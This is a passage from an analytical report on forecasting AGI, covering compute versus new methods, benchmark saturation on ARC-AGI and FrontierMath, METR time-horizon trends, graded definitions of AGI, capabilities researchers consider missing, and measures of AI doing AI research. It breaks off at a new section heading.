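Defenders of the hardware-only view can reply that the new methods were themselves a product of compute. The best evidence is reinforcement learning, which has far more to reward when a model solves a problem once in ten attempts than when it solves it once in a million. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Larger training runs were a big part of the reason they had become that good.

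Research also uses a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If more experiments lead to more discoveries, then growth in hardware also leads to new ideas.

The opposite reading is that compute would have been much less useful without the ideas. Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, because large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. The LSTM shows how much a missing idea can delay progress. Making up its factor of 352 takes more than three and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year, and 22 years if it grows 1.3-fold a year from cheaper chips alone. Investors also probably would not have paid for fivefold growth if the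 results had been that much worse.

The costs and dates suggest that computing power and new methods both mattered. Google's researchers trained their best translation model in 2017 on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. Many laboratories could have afforded that, so computing power does not explain why the transformer appeared in 2017 rather than a year or two earlier or later. Reasoning training depended more on computing power, because it needed a capable model to start from. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, two years before it released o1. Computing power probably determined the earliest possible date for reasoning training, and people then needed up to two more years to find a method that worked.

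## Do today's benchmarks show how far away general intelligence is?

A forecaster who can't date AGI from compute can try to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark would work as a milestone if its makers correctly predicted what a high score would mean. We can now check past benchmarks against this standard, because several that looked very hard when they came out have since become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

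### Puzzles that reward fast learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much.

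Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could meet that definition before it had learned to do any job, so it is not quite the definition used in this report.

Scores rose slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own account, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest got about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest the best result was 55.5%, and nobody won the $600,000 grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". That same month OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute. OpenAI probably already had something close to a solution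 when the foundation reached its conclusion.

The foundation was right to argue that making language models larger would not be enough, as models without reasoning training still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So o3's score marked the arrival of a new kind of system. This was a recognisable milestone other than hardware, although it didn't show how much work remained.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used harder rules, which take people about five minutes to work out. The winning contest entry that year scored 24%. The highest score that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists for a commercial model without extra software is 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

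The foundation thinks practice explains part of these gains. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 identified colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colour code, but the model's instructions didn't include that code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much its score depended on having seen it.

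### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at the first attempt.

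To score a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the system needs, then squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches the person on levels 1 to 3 and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the person on those three levels, it scores 10%.

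The squaring partly explains why scores looked so bad at launch and rose so fast. Until a system reaches human efficiency, halving its number of actions quadruples its score. Marking five-digit sums as right only if every digit is right also makes steady improvement look sudden.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The record rose to 1.5%, and then to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Alberto then wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

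The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. With the Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning and condenses the older parts when they get too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so memory mattered more than extra thinking.

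ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the test they took. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. His objection is reasonable, because one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

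Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

*ARC-AGI-3* had said that beating the benchmark would mean matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and it called the result a major milestone, but it did not call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

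That position is consistent, but it limits how much a forecaster can learn from the milestone. If the test's designers think a system could pass it while AGI is still far off, passing it can't be very strong evidence that AGI is near.

Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but it cost about nineteen times as much per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid a human tester about $18 for each game they solved.

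Practice may have helped here too, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Transfer tests like this expose degenerate solutions, and the results suggest that part of the jump to 30.2% came from training on similar games.

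### Research mathematics and short-lived tests

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Part of the rise in scores came from correcting the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the 98% is for a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Even so, AI solved nearly all of that set much sooner than mathematicians would have guessed. In 2024 Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest problems in the original collection and thought AI would need at least several years to solve them, and Tier 4 was meant to be harder.

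Passing Tier 4 shows that a system can answer closed questions at research level. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which unfinished ideas to keep working on, and Tier 4 doesn't test either skill.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | High score | Time from release to high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | About 5 years |
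| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 5% | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9%, with the adapter (September 2026) | 5 months |

Benchmark makers pick tasks that current systems fail, so each new test is a little beyond what those systems can do. How long it lasts depends on how fast AI is improving and how far beyond current systems the makers set it, not on how far away AGI is. The last column therefore isn't a countdown to AGI. Once a test is saturated, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get the same score.

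### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The research organisation METR tries to avoid this problem by using a measure that has no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. This time measures how difficult the tasks are, and the system usually works several times faster than people do.

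METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates. An AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

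p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the system completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

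| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are METR's from January 2026, before it corrected a mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks that month, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) reported that the change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Counting only from 2024, the estimate was 89 days.

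METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, and METR often had to guess how long they would take a person. If a system succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This measure can saturate as well, because the task set only extends to a certain length, even though time has no upper limit.

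### From a working day to a working month

Many forecasters extend the trend until the horizon reaches a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, that takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would reach a working month after about 11 months, in January 2027. If each takes 207 days, close to the seven months METR first estimated for the years since 2019, it would take about 26 months, until the spring of 2028.

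The starting point is also uncertain. With a doubling time of 89 days, the wait is about 15 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and about 4 months if it was 66 hours.

Either way, the result is a date when AI reaches a given task length. A system with a one-month horizon would have an even chance of completing a software, machine learning or cybersecurity job that would take a person new to the project a month. The job would have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR says that even a long horizon on such tasks would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as if it showed when AI will replace office workers.

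In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Benchmark extrapolations give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months of progress at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow rate.

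Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Its agents therefore succeeded more often at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March. Unless staff had started giving them easier work, the horizon on real tasks roughly doubled, or more than doubled, in seven months.

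METR has since made its tasks longer and less tidy, and published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where the work takes judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter more for AGI than another doubling on programming tasks, because the full range of cognitive work includes a lot of judgement.

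### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, much as Ho and colleagues did in their study of algorithmic progress. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, and assumes that a model's result depends on the difference between the two. When the best models score near the maximum on one benchmark, harder benchmarks can extend the scale, as long as some models have been tested on both.

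GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently grown by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and rely on similar kinds of tasks.

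Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper problem with any such index. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that one index point is the same amount of improvement at any score. If it isn't, we can use the index to rank models but not to tell whether progress is speeding up.

Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

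### What a trend adds

A single event, such as a winning score, changes a forecast only once, and it can mislead if the system used a shortcut to achieve it. With a trend, a forecaster can predict what comes next and check within months whether she was right.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the trend this way. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. That month, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but not much. The trend let him learn from the absence of very fast progress, which few single events would have let him do.

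Cotra had the opposite surprise with her January 2026 forecasts. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but five weeks later METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

The growth rate is also more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all the systems equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

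People can still read too much into a few data points. In November 2026 METR reported that test scores at Anthropic were rising about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Many forecasters brought their dates forward anyway. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects rapid progress but asks whether forecasters were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on one graph. Naam reports that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

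The main limitation of extrapolating a trend is that nobody knows what time horizon or index score AGI would have. If one forecaster thinks AGI needs a time horizon ten times as long as another does, they disagree by 3.3 doublings, which is 10 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. If they differ by a factor of a thousand, the gap is two and a half years at the fast rate and almost six at the slow one. A trend with a known slope can therefore narrow the range of dates only for people who already roughly agree on what would count as AGI.

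### Definitions that grade the distance

Several groups have tried to supply the end point by dividing the way to AGI into grades.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on how a system compares with skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
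| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" grades narrow systems separately from general ones, so Deep Blue can be a virtuoso at chess without counting as general. The 2023 paper put ChatGPT at the emerging level of general systems. It specifies how well a system must perform, but not which tasks to test or how many of them the system must pass, so two people who agree about every benchmark result could still place Astra on different levels.

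OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, are chatbots, reasoners that solve problems as well as an educated person, agents that act for their users, innovators that help invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The main objection is that OpenAI offered no evidence that the levels have to come in this order.

Events since then support the objection. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which sounds like the work of an innovator (level 4). Yet its agents (level 3) still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. If a system can reach part of level 4 before it has finished level 3, we can learn little from the level it has reached about how many steps remain.

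These levels also don't measure progress towards OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from real occupations.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score AI as a percentage. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which would score 100%. The score is the total for ten broad abilities, worth up to 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard model of human abilities in psychology.

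| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits rival definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength that psychologists had fixed the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing the results. It criticises the definition for not stating whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at every step, and for not requiring a system to apply what it can do to new conditions.

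Adding up the points is another weakness, because a high score in mathematics can make up for a lack of long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that rewards balance. A simple way to reward balance is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes the root. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, since neither can store long-term memories, and the measure would hide all the progress between them.

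For anyone who accepts this definition, GPT-5's zero for storing memories is a better guide to how far away AGI is than its total of 57%. AGI can't arrive while a necessary component is missing, and it is much easier to notice when a zero changes than to say what another point on the total is worth. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But 23 of those points are for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, none of which improved between the two models. Further progress in mathematics can't add to the total, because GPT-5 already has full marks there.

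## Which steps do researchers say are still to come?

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, an ability that several leading researchers say AI systems lack. Five of them have been especially clear about what they think must come before AGI.

| Researcher | What he says is missing | An event that would show it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | Learning continually after training | A system starts a new job and still remembers months later what its colleagues taught it |
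| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from the results of its own actions | A system learns many skills in an unfamiliar world without human examples, about as fast as an animal |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | A model of the physical world that it can use to plan | A robot does the housework in a home it has never seen |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | Reliable reasoning about cases unlike its training data | A system writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug |
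| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Consistency, long-term planning and original ideas | A system that knows only the physics of 1911 comes up with general relativity |

Marcus and Hassabis proposed the events beside their names. The other three are ways of testing the claims.

### Learning on the job

Karpathy expects it to take about a decade to build AI agents that can do the work of an employee or an intern. In October 2025 he said of current agents, in an interview with Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it".

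Patel compared how much data a language model stores per token of its training text with how much it stores per token of its input. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token of its input, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data, 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the input to working memory. People turn the useful parts of working memory into lasting knowledge, perhaps during sleep, but language models have no such process.

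In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to supply one. Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and then trained on them. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones, and most jobs require people to retain what they learn.

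Engineers can partly solve the problem by letting a system keep written notes. In January 2026, Cotra still thought that weak learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory explained why AI agents did worse than people on long, open-ended projects, even though they beat experts at many short tasks.

Another gap on Karpathy's list closed much faster. He said agents could not use a computer properly, meaning they could not reliably work with ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, people complete about 72%. The best AI systems completed about 12% in April 2024 and about 61% when Karpathy spoke. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4. The tasks are short, so a good score doesn't mean a system is a useful office worker, but a forecast of ten years for this ability would have been far too long.

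Patel told Karpathy he could easily see that continual learning was missing, but had no idea whether solving it would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy answered that the problems seemed difficult but solvable. Drawing on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

### Learning from experience

Sutton thinks language models lack more than memory. He told Patel in 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. An animal also has goals, so it can tell whether a result was good. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

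Google DeepMind's Dreamer is closer to what he wants. Its designers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It learned to predict the results of its actions and practised using those predictions. However, it needed weeks of play, while a skilled person needs about twenty minutes, and its designers had set small rewards for the steps leading to the diamond.

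Karpathy doubts that animals are a good model for building AI. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. He calls training on internet text a "crappy" version of evolution that gives a system a useful starting point for learning from experience.

This training takes an enormous amount of text. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. The best entries do well on tests of grammar but fall far short of a large model's general abilities. A model that gained those abilities from so little text would be a striking milestone, because it would show that researchers had found a much more efficient way for models to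 learn.

Karpathy suggests a related milestone. He thinks models rely too much on remembered facts, and he wants to remove most of them while keeping the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough for a very good core. People could test for this milestone by checking whether a small model that looks up its facts can reason as well as a large one.

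### The physical world

LeCun thinks young children learn from more data than large language models do, most of it through their eyes. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text he takes as typical for training a large language model. He concludes that a system can't reach human level by learning from text alone.

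The comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, since each moment of vision looks much like the one before. Children born blind also learn to reason well. But LeCun's claim about the missing ability doesn't depend on this comparison, and researchers can test it directly.

In 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta tested whether AI models could recognise physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing while it is behind a screen. Their test, IntPhys 2, is a set of videos, some of which show such events. People spotted the impossible events almost every time, but in complex scenes most of the AI models did no better than guessing.

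Meta also trained V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's ideas, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up an unfamiliar object and put it down in a new place, and succeeded 65 to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that training on video helps a robot plan, but moving one object is a very small part of housework.

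### Reliability and original ideas

Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass at least three of five tests: explaining a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turning mathematical proofs from published papers into a form a computer can check.

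AI systems have made the most uneven progress on the programming test. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, ten times the length Marcus required, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. But it did not meet his requirement that the code be bug-free. It failed some standard tests, and by the end, fixing one thing often broke another.

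Math Inc. reported in 2025 that its system, with help from mathematicians, had translated a proof of a major theorem about prime numbers in three weeks. That same year, Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens that were new to it, though it sometimes failed and it did not cook.

Hassabis also complains that AI systems are unreliable, because one that wins medals in mathematics can still get simple problems wrong. He has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. His test with general relativity would be very hard to pass by a shortcut, since nobody had written down the answer in 1911. It is also hard to carry out, because much less text exists from before then than companies use to train their models. Researchers in Zurich have trained small language models on texts from before 1913, but these are far too weak for the test.

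A system that passed the test would probably already be AGI, or very close to it, so the test is a good way to recognise AGI but gives little advance warning of it.

### Which ability should people watch?

Some missing abilities matter more than others because further abilities depend on them. Karpathy learned this at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent pressed keys almost at random, rarely earned a reward and so learned almost nothing. Engineers later built much better agents by starting with a language model. In hindsight, progress in language was an early sign that computer-using agents were coming.

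Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to identify such abilities in advance. Coal miners used to carry canaries because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. An artificial canary is an ability whose arrival warns that several others may follow. The method has three steps:

1. Ask experts from different fields what current systems can't do. A machine learning researcher should describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist should say which human abilities machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
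2. Have the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first makes progress on the second possible.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the only route to something important.

This small map is invented.

| Ability | What it needs first | Abilities it leads to directly | All later abilities that depend on it |
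|---|---|---|---|
| A. Storing new memories | Nothing on this list | B, C, D | 5 |
| B. Learning a job by doing it | A | E, G | 2 |
| C. Correcting old beliefs | A | E | 1 |
| D. Planning over months | A | E | 1 |
| E. Running a research project | B, C and D | None | 0 |
| F. Handling unfamiliar objects | Nothing on this list | G | 1 |
| G. Doing the housework in any home | B and F | None | 0 |

Storing new memories is the early warning sign, or "canary", because five of the other six abilities depend on it. Handling unfamiliar objects is needed for only one other ability, but no robot can do the housework without it, so the experts might add it as a bottleneck.

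The map doesn't show how long anything takes. Suppose each ability arrives one year after the ones it needs, except that planning over months takes ten years. If machines learned to store memories in 2027, they would learn jobs by doing them in 2028 but wouldn't run research projects until 2038. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that the gap could also be very short, leaving little time to act on the warning.

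The map can also leave out a route. If engineers found that written notes were good enough for learning a job and planning over months, the arrows from A to B and D would disappear. Only the arrow to C would remain, and A would no longer stand out as a canary. Solomonoff made this kind of mistake when he expected machines to need a general theory before they could read.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. They took the list of limits from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, and they stress that the result is only an illustration. They found three possible canaries:

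- representations that separate the parts of a situation, so that a system can keep track of which property belongs to which thing
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it
- the ability to reason about things that can't be seen directly, such as another person's intentions

Nobody seems to have validated the method. Cremer and Whittlestone described it as a prototype in 2021 and said the only way to find out its accuracy was to use it and track its predictions. When an anthology reprinted their paper in 2024, they were still presenting the method as a proposal.

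Later progress gives a rough check on their map, which made grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on the first canary. Language models became good at both without anyone announcing that the canary had arrived. It may have arrived unnoticed, because in 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models attach internal tags to the people and things in a text that help them track what properties each one has. But models could already write grammatical English by then, so even if these tags were the canary, researchers found them too late for them to serve as a warning.

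Flexible memory has been a better milestone so far. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to unlock continual learning, and AI systems still do badly at both. That fits their map, though the two abilities are so similar that we would expect them to arrive together anyway. Flexible memory is also easier to track, because researchers can test whether a system remembers what it learned last month.

### AI systems that do AI research

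Better memory would be only one component of AGI, and AI systems that do AI research could help build all the others. They have already begun useful work on self-improvement, Solomonoff's milestone C. Forecasters now want to know how much of the research these systems do and how much they speed it up.

| Marker | Who uses it | What it requires | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The AI Futures Project | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | A forecasting target with no direct test |
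| Automated research intern | OpenAI | AI does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this |
| Research that AI "leads" | Anthropic | AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | Under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August |

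An automated coder is hard to observe because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. Indirect measures, such as the share of code that AI writes, can mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing all the code Claude produces. As long as the company needs people to check the code, AI can write most of it without being able to replace the engineers.

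By OpenAI's own figures, its agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, which seems to conflict with its claim. But OpenAI doesn't say how often an intern has to succeed, and a system that completes one three-day task in five could still be useful if a person catches the failures. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI does large pieces of work under close direction at AL3 and leads at AL4. Over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, but none had reached AL5. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and introduce a solution on its own, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

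Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records and internal messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One Claude model then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another graded it. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a task, both models could make the same mistake.

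No one has published an independent check of OpenAI's claim or Anthropic's 26%. Outsiders can test whether AI systems can do research, but the results depend on the kind of research. On a benchmark where AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

New research is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that judgement is a bigger obstacle than programming.

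### From more help to faster progress

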